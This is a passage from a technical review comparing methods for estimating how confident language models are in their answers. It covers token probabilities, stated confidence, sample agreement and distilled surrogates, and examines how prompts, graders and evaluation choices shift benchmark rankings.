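3. At the same time, train a second network to tell the small model's responses from the closed model's, and penalise the small model when the network succeeds.
4. For a new question, run the small model over the closed model's answer and read the logits at each token.

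The last step scores the answer that the user received, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues score the surrogate's own choice. At each token, the method takes the $K$ largest logits $z_k$, replaces any negative ones with zero to get $\alpha_k$, and computes

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

as a measure of missing knowledge. It multiplies this by a second measure of how evenly the logits are spread, and averages the result over the most uncertain tokens.

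Token probabilities can't replace the logits in this formula. Logits of 20 and 17 give the same two probabilities as logits of 5 and 2, but EU is 0.05 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. The formula counts high logits as strong evidence. It isn't obvious why it should, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the ordinary training loss depends only on the probabilities.

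With GPT-4 as the closed model, the average AUROC on three question sets was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the best alternative. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the sampling methods did unusually badly in this test. Semantic entropy, for example, had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TriviaQA, far below what other researchers have reported for it.

Distillation also contributed little. On TruthfulQA, the small model's AUROC for GPT-4's answers was 0.778 before distillation and 0.808 afterwards, so most of the signal was available from an ordinary open model that had not been trained on GPT-4's outputs. A larger stand-in isn't always better. For answers from Llama 2 70B, a distilled model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.80, while the versions with 1 billion and 8 billion both scored about 0.78.

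Cui and colleagues graded TruthfulQA answers by their similarity to reference answers. This grading method may reward typical wording to which a small model also assigns high probability. On the other two datasets, where a language model graded the answers, the AUROCs were lower, at 0.70 and 0.69.

### Labels and calls

The table compares what each method requires. "Calls" means calls to the model that answers the user's question, including the answer itself.

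| Method | Graded answers | Calls per new question | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | None | 1 plus the samples | Sentence comparison |
| BSDetector | None | 1 plus the samples and a review | Comparison of answers |
| SteerConf | None | 1 per prompt | None |
| DiNCo | None | Samples, plus rival answers with confidences | Entailment model |
| Surrogate probability | None, or some to choose $\alpha$ | 1 | One answer from an open model |
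| APRICOT | About 12,000 for training | 1 | The trained classifier |
| Regression on response features | Yes, possibly from another model | Several | None beyond the regression |
| Follow-up questions | Yes | 1 plus one per question | None beyond the regression |
| Agreement with another model | None | 1 | One answer from that model |
| Distillation | None | 1, after at least 1,000 for training | The distilled model |

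CoCoA is the only method in the table that needs token probabilities from the model that answers.

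## How the families compare on question-answering benchmarks

Most researchers who propose a confidence score compare it with only a few other methods, using their own prompts and grading. Benchmarks test many methods on the same questions but rarely cover every family. Those of closed models usually have to omit methods that use token probabilities, and always omit those that use hidden states. Older benchmarks predate the better ways of asking models to state their confidence.

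### Token probabilities and sampling on base models

The LM-Polygraph benchmark (Vashurin et al., 2024) is a good reference point because it tests token probabilities, agreement, P(True) and density scores on the same base models. It uses CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K, with up to 2,000 questions from most sets and 100 per subject from MMLU. It marks MMLU and GSM8K answers as right or wrong. For CoQA and TriviaQA, a separate model, AlignScore, rates how well the reply supports the reference answer, so a correct reply with an added explanation can still get full credit.

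The table gives the PRR for Mistral 7B, with at most 50% of answers rejected. HUQ-MD combines a ranking by Mahalanobis distance with a ranking by token probabilities. The team includes the inventors of HUQ-MD and of claim-conditioned probability.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
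| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| SAR | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Degree measure | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| P(True) | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

Sequence probability requires no computation beyond generating the answer, and no method in the table has a higher mean. With Stable LM 2 12B, the other base model, it again tied for the highest mean, at 0.43. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many papers omit this baseline and compare new methods with weaker, entropy-based ones.

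Sampling helped where answers can be worded in several ways. On CoQA and TriviaQA, the degree measure beat sequence probability by 0.02 to 0.04 with Mistral and by 0.07 to 0.09 with Stable LM. On MMLU, which is multiple choice, it trailed by 0.06 with Mistral and 0.17 with Stable LM. This makes sense because repeated samples only estimate the probability of an option letter, which sequence probability gives directly, so sampling mostly adds noise.

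The density scores are the benchmark's only test of hidden states, and by themselves they were close to useless outside GSM8K. HUQ-MD scored much higher, but the hidden states seem to have helped it only on GSM8K, where its PRR was 0.48 against 0.31 for length-normalised probability with Mistral, and 0.50 against 0.43 with Stable LM. On the other three sets, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other for both models.

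Vashurin and colleagues recommend token probabilities for short outputs and sampling for long ones, based on results grouped by output length. Those results cover translation and summarisation as well as question answering. For outputs of one or two characters, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 and the degree measure 0.64. For outputs longer than 210 characters, the figures were 0.26 and 0.63.

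Those numbers are weaker support for the advice on long outputs than they appear. Semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.68 on outputs of 139 to 210 characters, but with Stable LM it reached only 0.30 on summarisation and 0.12 to 0.13 on translation under the same grading. The 0.68 comes from pooled tasks, so it probably partly reflects how well semantic entropy separates easy tasks from hard ones. On GSM8K, the question set with the longest answers, the degree measure did worse than sequence probability with both models.

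### The same benchmark with text-only access

Vashurin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and the instruction-tuned versions of the two open models, using only the text the models generated. The table shows the PRR for GPT-4o-mini.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue measure | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Share of the most common answer | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Stated number with the answer | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
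| Stated number afterwards | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, then a stated number afterwards | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Several guesses, numbers afterwards | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Phrase with the answer | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Agreement measures scored higher on CoQA and TriviaQA, while stated confidence scored higher on MMLU. Averaged over the three sets, the best stated-confidence score nearly matched the eigenvalue measure (0.40 against 0.42). Stated confidence worked less well with the smaller models. With Stable LM, its best score averaged 0.25, against 0.38 for the eigenvalue measure.

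In these results, the eigenvalue measure, one of the more elaborate agreement measures, had a higher average PRR than a plain count of identical answers, by 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.05 for Mistral and 0.06 for Stable LM. The gain is real but modest for the extra work of comparing every pair of answers.

### Four families of score on one small model

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compares stated confidence, agreement, sequence probability and the combined CoCoA score on Llama 3.2 3B. The test sets are TriviaQA, GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and SQuAD without its unanswerable questions. Most scores cover 500 questions per set (310 for SQuAD). The table gives the AUROC, with the accuracy of the scored answers in brackets.

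| Question set | Stated number | Stated, five samples | Agreement, five samples | Sequence probability | CoCoA, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.65 (78%) | 0.64 (77%) | not reported | 0.67 (79%) | 0.69 (79%) |
| SQuAD | 0.57 (87%) | 0.75 (85%) | 0.76 (83%) | 0.84 (89%) | 0.84 (89%) |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 (50%) | 0.69 (50%) | 0.79 (51%) | 0.84 (61%) | 0.84 (61%) |
| GSM8K | 0.55 (65%) | 0.74 (78%) | not reported | 0.84 (69%) | 0.79 (68%) |

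A single stated confidence score performed worst on SQuAD and GSM8K. On the other two datasets, only the five-sample version did worse, by about 0.01. On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it was right 65% of the time.

Accuracy differs between the columns, so they don't all cover the same answers. On TriviaQA, the model was right 61% of the time when confidence came from sequence probability, but only 50% when it also had to state its confidence. Part of the gap between 0.70 and 0.84 may therefore come from the prompt or the mix of errors rather than the confidence score.

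Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall and improves both calibration and discrimination. The AUROCs give little support for the claim about discrimination. Compared with sequence probability, CoCoA's AUROC was about 0.01 higher on BoolQ and SQuAD, the same on TriviaQA and 0.05 lower on GSM8K. CoCoA also used ten extra samples per question.

The evidence on calibration has a different weakness. Sequence probability and CoCoA start as uncertainty scores $U$ with no upper limit, and the researchers turned them into confidence using the test answers themselves:

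$$c = 1 - \frac{\min(U, q_{0.98}) - U_{\min}}{q_{0.98} - U_{\min}}$$

where $q_{0.98}$ is the 98th percentile of $U$ on the test set. This uses no labels, but it sends the most certain answer to 1 and the least certain 2% to 0, however accurate the model is. On BoolQ the average confidence came out at 59% for answers that were right 79% of the time. The unscaled probability of a one-word answer might well have been better calibrated.

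Some of the reported calibration errors also can't be right as they stand. An ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, because gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the overall figures but not in the ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\geq\; \left|\,\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}\,\right|$$

The five-sample stated score on GSM8K has a reported accuracy of 78%, an average confidence of 47% and an ECE of 0.145. But ECE can't be smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so it should be at least 0.31. Three other rows, one on GSM8K and two on SQuAD, have the same problem. The averages and the ECEs may cover different sets of answers, but the inconsistency makes the study's AUROCs better evidence than its calibration figures.

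The researchers also tested a system that answered only when the rescaled CoCoA confidence exceeded 0.8. On TriviaQA it answered 53% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 87%. On GSM8K it answered 39%, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. The researchers don't give the same figures for sequence probability, which would probably have done about as well on TriviaQA, since the AUROCs were equal.

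### Text-only methods on newer models

Wang and Zhang ran the largest comparison of text-only methods here, with 24 methods and four models. For open-ended questions, they took 500 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, and GPT-5.1 judged each answer against the reference. The models reasoned before answering under nearly every method, which kept average accuracy at about 69% to 70% for most methods. This makes the AUROCs easier to compare across methods than those from Llama 3.2.

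The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets. SelfCheckGPT had the best average of the eleven pure sampling methods. The researchers ignored the "none of the above" option when picking the answer from a stated distribution.

| Model | One stated number | One stated distribution | Distribution, five samples | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.826 | 0.801 |
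| Qwen3-30B | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.750 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.783 |

On average, a single reply with a stated distribution performs nearly as well as SelfCheckGPT, which needs five more answers. For GPT-5 mini, the single reply was clearly better. The difference between models is largest on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-4B's single stated number ranked answers much worse than SelfCheckGPT did (0.74 against 0.84), while GPT-5 mini's ranked them better (0.79 against 0.72). The older finding that agreement between answers beats stated confidence on trivia may therefore not hold for stronger models.

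Averaging the distribution over samples seems to have slightly lowered GPT-5 mini's overall AUROC. The drop comes entirely from CoQA, where the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.73. This may be partly chance, because the model got only about 28 of the 500 CoQA questions wrong, which gives each of these two AUROCs a standard error of roughly 0.04. On the other two sets, averaging raised the model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85.

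Combined methods did about as well as the averaged distribution. SteerConf reached an average AUROC of 0.826, DiNCo 0.817 and BSDetector 0.776. BSDetector didn't beat SelfCheckGPT, which is a little surprising because it uses the same samples as the agreement methods and adds a self-review. SteerConf led the averaged distribution by only 0.001, which is not a meaningful difference with test sets of this size, and its average ECE was almost twice as high (0.162 against 0.086).

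Making models debate helped less than the computation it requires would suggest. Collab, in which five agents with assigned roles propose answers and five more reconsider them, had an average AUROC of 0.787. Wang and Zhang think that agents with minority answers switched to the majority answer even when it was wrong. ArgLLMs builds a tree of arguments for and against an answer, has the model rate how plausible each one is, and combines these ratings into a confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.721, no better than asking the model for a single confidence score. If the model overrates its own arguments, that overconfidence carries over into the combined score.

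### What averaging over samples adds

Averaging stated confidence over five samples raised the AUROC for every way of asking that Wang and Zhang tried.

| Way of asking | AUROC, one reply | AUROC, five samples | ECE, one reply | ECE, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Two guesses with numbers | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| Full distribution | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
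| Phrase | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |

It would be natural to read this as the removal of noise from the stated numbers, but much of the gain probably comes from agreement. Wang and Zhang group the sampled answers by meaning and average the confidence for each group. They add that a few stray answers can noticeably lower the result, which would happen only if they divide by all the samples and not just by those in the group. In that case, the score for group $g$ among $M$ samples is

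$$C_g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in g} c_i = \frac{|g|}{M} \times \bar{c}_g$$

or the vote share times the group's average stated confidence. If four of five replies name Canberra with a confidence of 0.6 each, Canberra scores 0.48. This is a combined method in all but name, and it explains why it performs like one.

Hobelsberger and colleagues weight the votes differently, dividing the total confidence of the replies that match the most common answer by the total confidence of all the replies. If the model states the same confidence every time, the result is just the vote share. This must have been nearly the case on GSM8K, where almost every stated confidence was close to 100%, so the rise in AUROC from 0.55 to 0.74 came from agreement among the replies, not from their stated confidence.

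Their formula also discards the stated confidence when all the replies agree. Five identical answers score 1 whether the model stated 0.9 or 0.3 for each, while the formula above would return 0.9 or 0.3. That may be one reason their version brought no gain on TriviaQA, where a single stated confidence already ranked answers fairly well.

Averaging also lowers confidence, which helps only an overconfident model. Qwen3-4B was right on about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions, and its ECE with one stated number was 0.64. Averaging halved this to 0.32, and averaging the stated distribution reduced it to 0.08. GPT-5 mini was right on 96% of the CoQA questions and had an ECE of 0.01, which averaging raised to 0.11.

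A cheaper variant asks for all five answers in a single call. On Llama 3.2, Hobelsberger and colleagues found that this raised or lowered the AUROC of stated confidence by about 0.03 on average. A user who pays per call could reasonably start with this variant.

### Multiple-choice questions

The ranking of the methods changes considerably when questions have fixed answer options. Wang and Zhang tested this with 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, averaging the figures over the same four models.

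| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.692 | 0.166 |
| One stated number | 0.758 | 0.173 |
| SteerConf | 0.765 | 0.099 |
| One stated distribution | 0.795 | 0.089 |
| Distribution, five samples | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| UF Calibration | 0.856 | 0.120 |
| T3 | 0.858 | 0.134 |

The two methods with the highest AUROCs work only when the answer options are known. T3 has the model write an explanation for every option, then judge its answer given all the explanations. UF Calibration multiplies a measure of how little the sampled answers vary by a measure of how consistently the model selects an option. For the second measure, it replaces the text of the model's chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model selects that option again.

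T3's explanations can also mislead the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 66% of the questions correctly with T3 and 78% with an ordinary prompt, so a user would get a better confidence score but worse answers.

Semantic entropy had the lowest AUROC in the table, and SteerConf, which led on open-ended questions, did only about as well as a single stated confidence score. TruthfulQA puts agreement-based methods at a disadvantage because models tend to repeat the misconceptions it targets. But GPT-4o-mini's results on MMLU in LM-Polygraph show a similar pattern, and MMLU wasn't built around misconceptions. Asking a model to compare the options seems to give more information than counting how often it picks one.

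When users can see token probabilities, these are a strong option: they were the best confidence scores on MMLU for both of LM-Polygraph's base models. It is less clear whether they keep that lead in assistants. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2025) compared token probabilities, stated numbers and the confidence implied by a reply's wording across 80 models on MMLU-Pro. Confidence implied by wording was the best calibrated and the best at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

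That is hard to reconcile with the other benchmarks, where phrases did badly. Phrases had the lowest AUROC of the four ways of asking that Wang and Zhang tried, and they were GPT-4o-mini's weakest form of stated confidence in LM-Polygraph. Both studies used fixed tables to convert phrases into numbers, so the conversion may matter more than whether the model uses words or digits.

### Medical consultations

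Unlike a trivia or exam question, a patient's first message usually leaves out information needed to answer it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on diagnosis as information about the patient accumulated. Ten of the methods use token probabilities from a single answer, thirteen use agreement among samples, and four have the model judge its own answer. The cases come from DDXPlus (171 synthetic patients), MediTOD (231 real conversations between doctors and patients) and MedQA (181 exam cases with the answer options removed).

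The researchers gave two language models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each case, and asked for a diagnosis and a confidence score each time. A good score should separate right diagnoses from wrong ones and rise as the evidence makes the diagnosis more accurate, so they measured both the AUROC and the correlation between confidence and accuracy.

No family did best on every benchmark. Some self-judgement methods did better than the others on DDXPlus and MediTOD but markedly worse than token probabilities and agreement on MedQA. Ren and colleagues argue that specialist vocabulary distorts token probabilities and that the uneven frequency of diagnoses distorts agreement. More generally, they point out that a diagnosis can be premature even when it fits everything the patient has said so far. A model may give such a diagnosis in every sample and assign it a high probability, because nothing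 it has read contradicts it.

Their own method, MedConf, addresses this by checking what is missing from the patient's account. It retrieves reference material on the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms, and has the model mark each one as supported, missing or contradicted. The confidence is a weighted sum of these marks. With Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 above the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes some very weak methods, so exceeding it is easier than beating the best one, but the researchers also report that MedConf outperformed the leading existing methods on all three datasets.

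### Which family led under which conditions

The table brings these results together. The costs are per question and leave out any labelled data for recalibration.

| Condition | Leading scores | Size of the lead | Cost beyond one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, open base models | Sequence and claim-conditioned probability | PRR of 0.47 to 0.52, against 0.35 to 0.41 for the degree measure | None for sequence probability |
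| Multiple choice, text only | T3 and UF Calibration | AUROC of 0.86, against 0.80 for one stated distribution | An explanation of every option, or repeated sampling and follow-up questions |
| Trivia, small open models | Sequence probability or agreement, depending on the study | AUROC of 0.84 against 0.79 in one study, PRR of 0.63 against 0.67 in another | None, or several samples |
| Open-ended questions, text only, one call | Stated distribution | AUROC of 0.77, against 0.72 for one number | A slightly longer reply |
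| Open-ended questions, text only, several calls | SteerConf, or a stated distribution averaged over samples | AUROC of 0.83, against 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT | About four more calls |
| GSM8K, small open models | Mostly token probabilities | AUROC of 0.84, against 0.74 for five-sample stated confidence | None |
| Diagnosis from partial information | No consistent leader among the general methods | Order reverses between datasets | Varies |

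The choice of method depends largely on what the user can access. For a user who can see token probabilities, sequence probability is a good first choice because it needs no extra model calls and is hard to beat on short answers. A user who sees only text can get most of the available benefit from a well-designed prompt, and then has to decide whether another 0.05 of AUROC is worth five times the price. All of these differences in performance may shrink or reverse with a different grader, prompt or measure.

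The table omits trained correctness probes because none of these benchmarks includes one. The closest evidence comes from papers that used a probe as a baseline, and their results are inconsistent. A probe ranked answers much worse than semantic entropy did in the *Nature* study, but in the Rewarding Doubt experiments on TriviaQA, a probe did as well as agreement and better than sequence probability.

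Researchers outside the companies have no evidence of this kind for the strongest closed models because they can't read the hidden states. They have trained probes on open models, mostly with up to about 30 billion parameters, and the signal may be stronger or weaker in much larger models. Stated confidence seems to improve as models become more capable, so a probe could add less. A developer could settle the question by publishing the AUROCs of a probe and a stated distribution on the same answers.

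## How measurement choices change the comparison

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so the same answer can have a high token-based confidence score after one prompt and a low one after another. Most comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence use a single prompt for each, and some also compare different answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the prompt.

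### The same answers after different prompts

The experiment used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, all without answer options. This gave 20 combinations of model and question set, each with 734 to 1,155 answers. For each question, Kim and Kang took four steps:

1. Ask the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues.
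2. Save the guess and the stated probability, and grade the guess.
3. Put the saved guess after a different prompt and compute the probability of each of its tokens there.
4. Take the geometric mean of those probabilities as the token score.

The third step requires full access. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of token score |
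|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Answer:" in the assistant's turn | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original prompt, which also asks for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, because neither the stated numbers nor the grades changed. It ranked answers better than the token score computed after a bare question, but worse than the one computed after the original prompt. The token score's AUROC was higher after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. In 13 of them, which signal had the higher AUROC depended on the prompt, and in eight the 95% intervals for the difference between the signals excluded zero for both prompts.

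The average ECE of the token score barely moved, from 0.309 to 0.308, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The average token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten combinations where accuracy was above one half, and in none where it was below. The signal with the lower ECE also changed in eight combinations.

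Most of the AUROC gain came from the instruction to give a short guess. Removing the request for a probability from the original prompt barely changed the ranking. The instruction probably helps by changing the format of the answer. Without it, the model is likely to begin "The capital of Australia is", so "Canberra" has a low probability as the first word even if the model can answer correctly.

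Another possible explanation is that the original prompt has an advantage on the answers it produced, because greedy decoding chose the tokens that were most probable after that prompt. Kim and Kang tested this with answers that the models had written under the short-guess instruction. For these answers, the token score's AUROC was 0.573 after the bare question, 0.730 after the original prompt and 0.775 after the short-guess prompt. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on scoring an answer under the prompt that produced it.

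### Why earlier studies could disagree

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve such comparisons, covering fifteen probability-based methods. According to the papers, six of the methods took their scores from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used a prompt that did. Readers have to infer the prompt for the other four.

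Two research groups could therefore test the same models on the same questions and correctly reach opposite conclusions about which method is better. This might explain the disagreement, but Kim and Kang haven't shown that it does, because they didn't rerun the earlier studies, which also used different models, questions and measures.

Every prompt influences the comparison, so the prompt should suit the intended use. If a system scores its own answers to decide which to show, the natural choice is the prompt that produced them. Under that prompt, the token score ranked answers better on average than stated confidence did. A threshold set on these answers doesn't carry over to answers from other sources, which tend to have lower token scores.

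### Larger models, base models and answer options

The effect was at least as large in bigger models. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.20 to 0.30 on average in three Qwen2.5 models (14 to 72 billion parameters) and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral, compared with 0.19 in the main test. The token score's AUROC rose in all 16 combinations.

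In base models, the average change was 0.14, and the token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. These models often did not follow the requested format, so only 16% of the questions remained for Llama-3-8B and 12% for Ministral-3-8B. The results may therefore not represent the models' usual answers.

With multiple-choice questions, the average change in AUROC fell to 0.04, and which signal ranked better never changed. This supports the format explanation, because even the simpler prompt asked for a single letter.

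### Stated confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang also inserted their own answers after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the models gave the dataset's main reference answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative wording listed, although both were correct. The main wording was also much closer to how the models wrote their own correct answers.

Correct answers received, on average, only 0.056 more stated confidence than plausible wrong answers to the same questions, taken from other models. The correct answer received higher confidence in 32% of pairs and lower confidence in 22%, and the rest were tied. With ties counted as half, stated confidence favoured the correct answer 55% of the time. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in the main test, but that test compared answers to different questions, so much of the ranking may reflect which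 questions are hard. The two results are not fully comparable because the pairs came from questions that at least one other model got wrong, which were harder than average.

When the model answered a question wrongly, its stated confidence was about the same for its own answer as for the correct one. Stated confidence from models of this size is therefore a poor way to choose between competing answers to the same question.

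### How the grader defines a correct answer

Kim and Kang's usual rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. When they required an exact match, average accuracy fell from 49% to 39% (excluding TruthfulQA, where almost nothing matched exactly). The stricter rule changed the ECE gap between stated confidence and the token score by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

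For example, suppose accuracy is 0.50, the token score is always 0.15 and stated confidence is always 0.85. Both have an ECE of 0.35. If a stricter grader lowers accuracy to 0.40, the ECE of the token score falls to 0.25 and the ECE of stated confidence rises to 0.45. If both scores had been above accuracy, as they were after the original prompt, both ECEs would have risen by 0.10.

Many studies grade by word overlap instead. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Its F1 version combines precision, the matching share of the answer's words, with recall, the matching share of the reference's words. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", precision is 1/6 and recall is 1, so

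$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{6} + 1} = 0.29$$

The answer counts as correct with a cut-off of 0.1 and wrong with 0.5, and published evaluations have used both. Recall alone avoids this problem, but it also gives a full score to "Canberra or Sydney".

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven methods of grading answers and had four people mark each of 450 answers. AlignScore and a large language model prompted to judge answers agreed best with the human markers, while most of the word-overlap and embedding methods agreed poorly. Changing the grading method also changed the ranking of the eight confidence methods.

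### When length affects both the score and the grade

Random grading errors do limited harm to a ranking of methods. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a grader that reverses each grade with probability $p$, which holds exactly if half the answers are correct:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + p$$

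With $p = 0.1$, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same.

Grading errors are more serious when they depend on something the confidence score also uses, such as answer length. Suppose a test has 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are correct. A score that ranks short answers above long ones has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects ten of the 25 correct long answers, that AUROC rises to 0.60, although length is still unrelated to correctness.

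Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with real confidence methods under word-overlap grading, but came last when models graded the answers. Sequence probability benefits from the same bias because it is usually lower for longer answers, which casts doubt on its good results in some early studies. Its good results in the LM-Polygraph benchmark are more credible because that benchmark used AlignScore for the open-ended questions.

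Models used to judge answers have biases too. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model supplies the confidence score and judges the answer, its judging errors may make the score look better than it is. A probe can gain a similar advantage by learning the tendencies of the grader that labelled its training data.

Judges can also be inconsistent. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of an AUROC can be up to 0.04 with a single judge, as large as many of the gaps between methods in the benchmarks. The difference between two methods may be more stable when both are tested on the same grades, because they share some of this noise. Averaging the AUROC over four different judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and the benefit of adding more judges tapers off after about ten.

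Researchers can also easily make a method look better by choosing a favourable grader. Under an average of several judges, minimum token probability ranked among the top three of 14 methods in 12.5% of the tests. When Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the most favourable grader for it, the figure rose to 50%. For semantic entropy, it rose from 12.5% to 33%.

### Ties and missing thresholds

Confidence scores with few distinct values also limit the choice of rejection thresholds. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) studies this problem on four classification tasks. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values, and more than half its ratings were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave 97.9% accuracy on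 the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%.

Drawing a curve of accuracy against rejection requires interpolating between these points. Linear interpolation connects them with straight lines, as if accuracy improved steadily with each extra rejection. Stepwise interpolation counts no improvement until the next threshold. The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over the four tasks.

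| Score | Linear | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, average of several samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement falls from first place to last. Much of its lead comes from the end of the curve, where accuracy is set to 1 by convention once the system has rejected everything. For a model with 65% accuracy, a constant confidence score would have an area under the curve of 0.825 with linear interpolation, higher than any method in the table, and 0.65 with stepwise interpolation.

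Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the stepwise version. It can slightly understate a system's performance, because the system could accept a random part of a tied group. Averaging over random orders, as Kim and Kang do, accounts for this option.

Weighting the digits of the model's stated confidence by their token probabilities breaks most of the ties between answers. On SST-2 it produced 630 distinct values, and the system could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. The average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main benefit was a wider choice of thresholds.

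### Scores rescaled on the test set

When researchers use the test set to rescale scores, as Hobelsberger and colleagues did, an answer's confidence depends on the other answers in the test. On their scale, if the smallest uncertainty is 0, an uncertainty of 1 becomes a confidence of 0.8 when the 98th percentile is 5, but 0.5 when it is 2. A user with a single new answer cannot calculate this percentile.

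The solution is to fit the scale on separate answers that come from the same prompt. Kim and Kang fitted a recalibration function under one prompt and applied it under another. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a function fitted under the second prompt. The average difference was between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the function and the direction of transfer.

The number of bins in the ECE mattered much less. The better signal differed between the bare question and the original prompt in eight combinations, and that count stayed the same with anywhere from 5 to 50 bins.

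### Several right answers and ambiguous questions

Even a careful comparison applies only to the kinds of questions it includes. Goloburda and colleagues compared confidence methods on the three versions of their questions, both separately and mixed together. The table shows some of the PRRs, averaged over five models. Semantic density measures how much of the samples' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the one given.

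| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Eigenvalue measure | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated number afterwards | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

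Semantic density and stated confidence were the two best scores in the table on questions with one right answer, but the two worst on the full mixture. A reader who looked only at the first column would choose one of them, even for a system whose users often ask vague questions.

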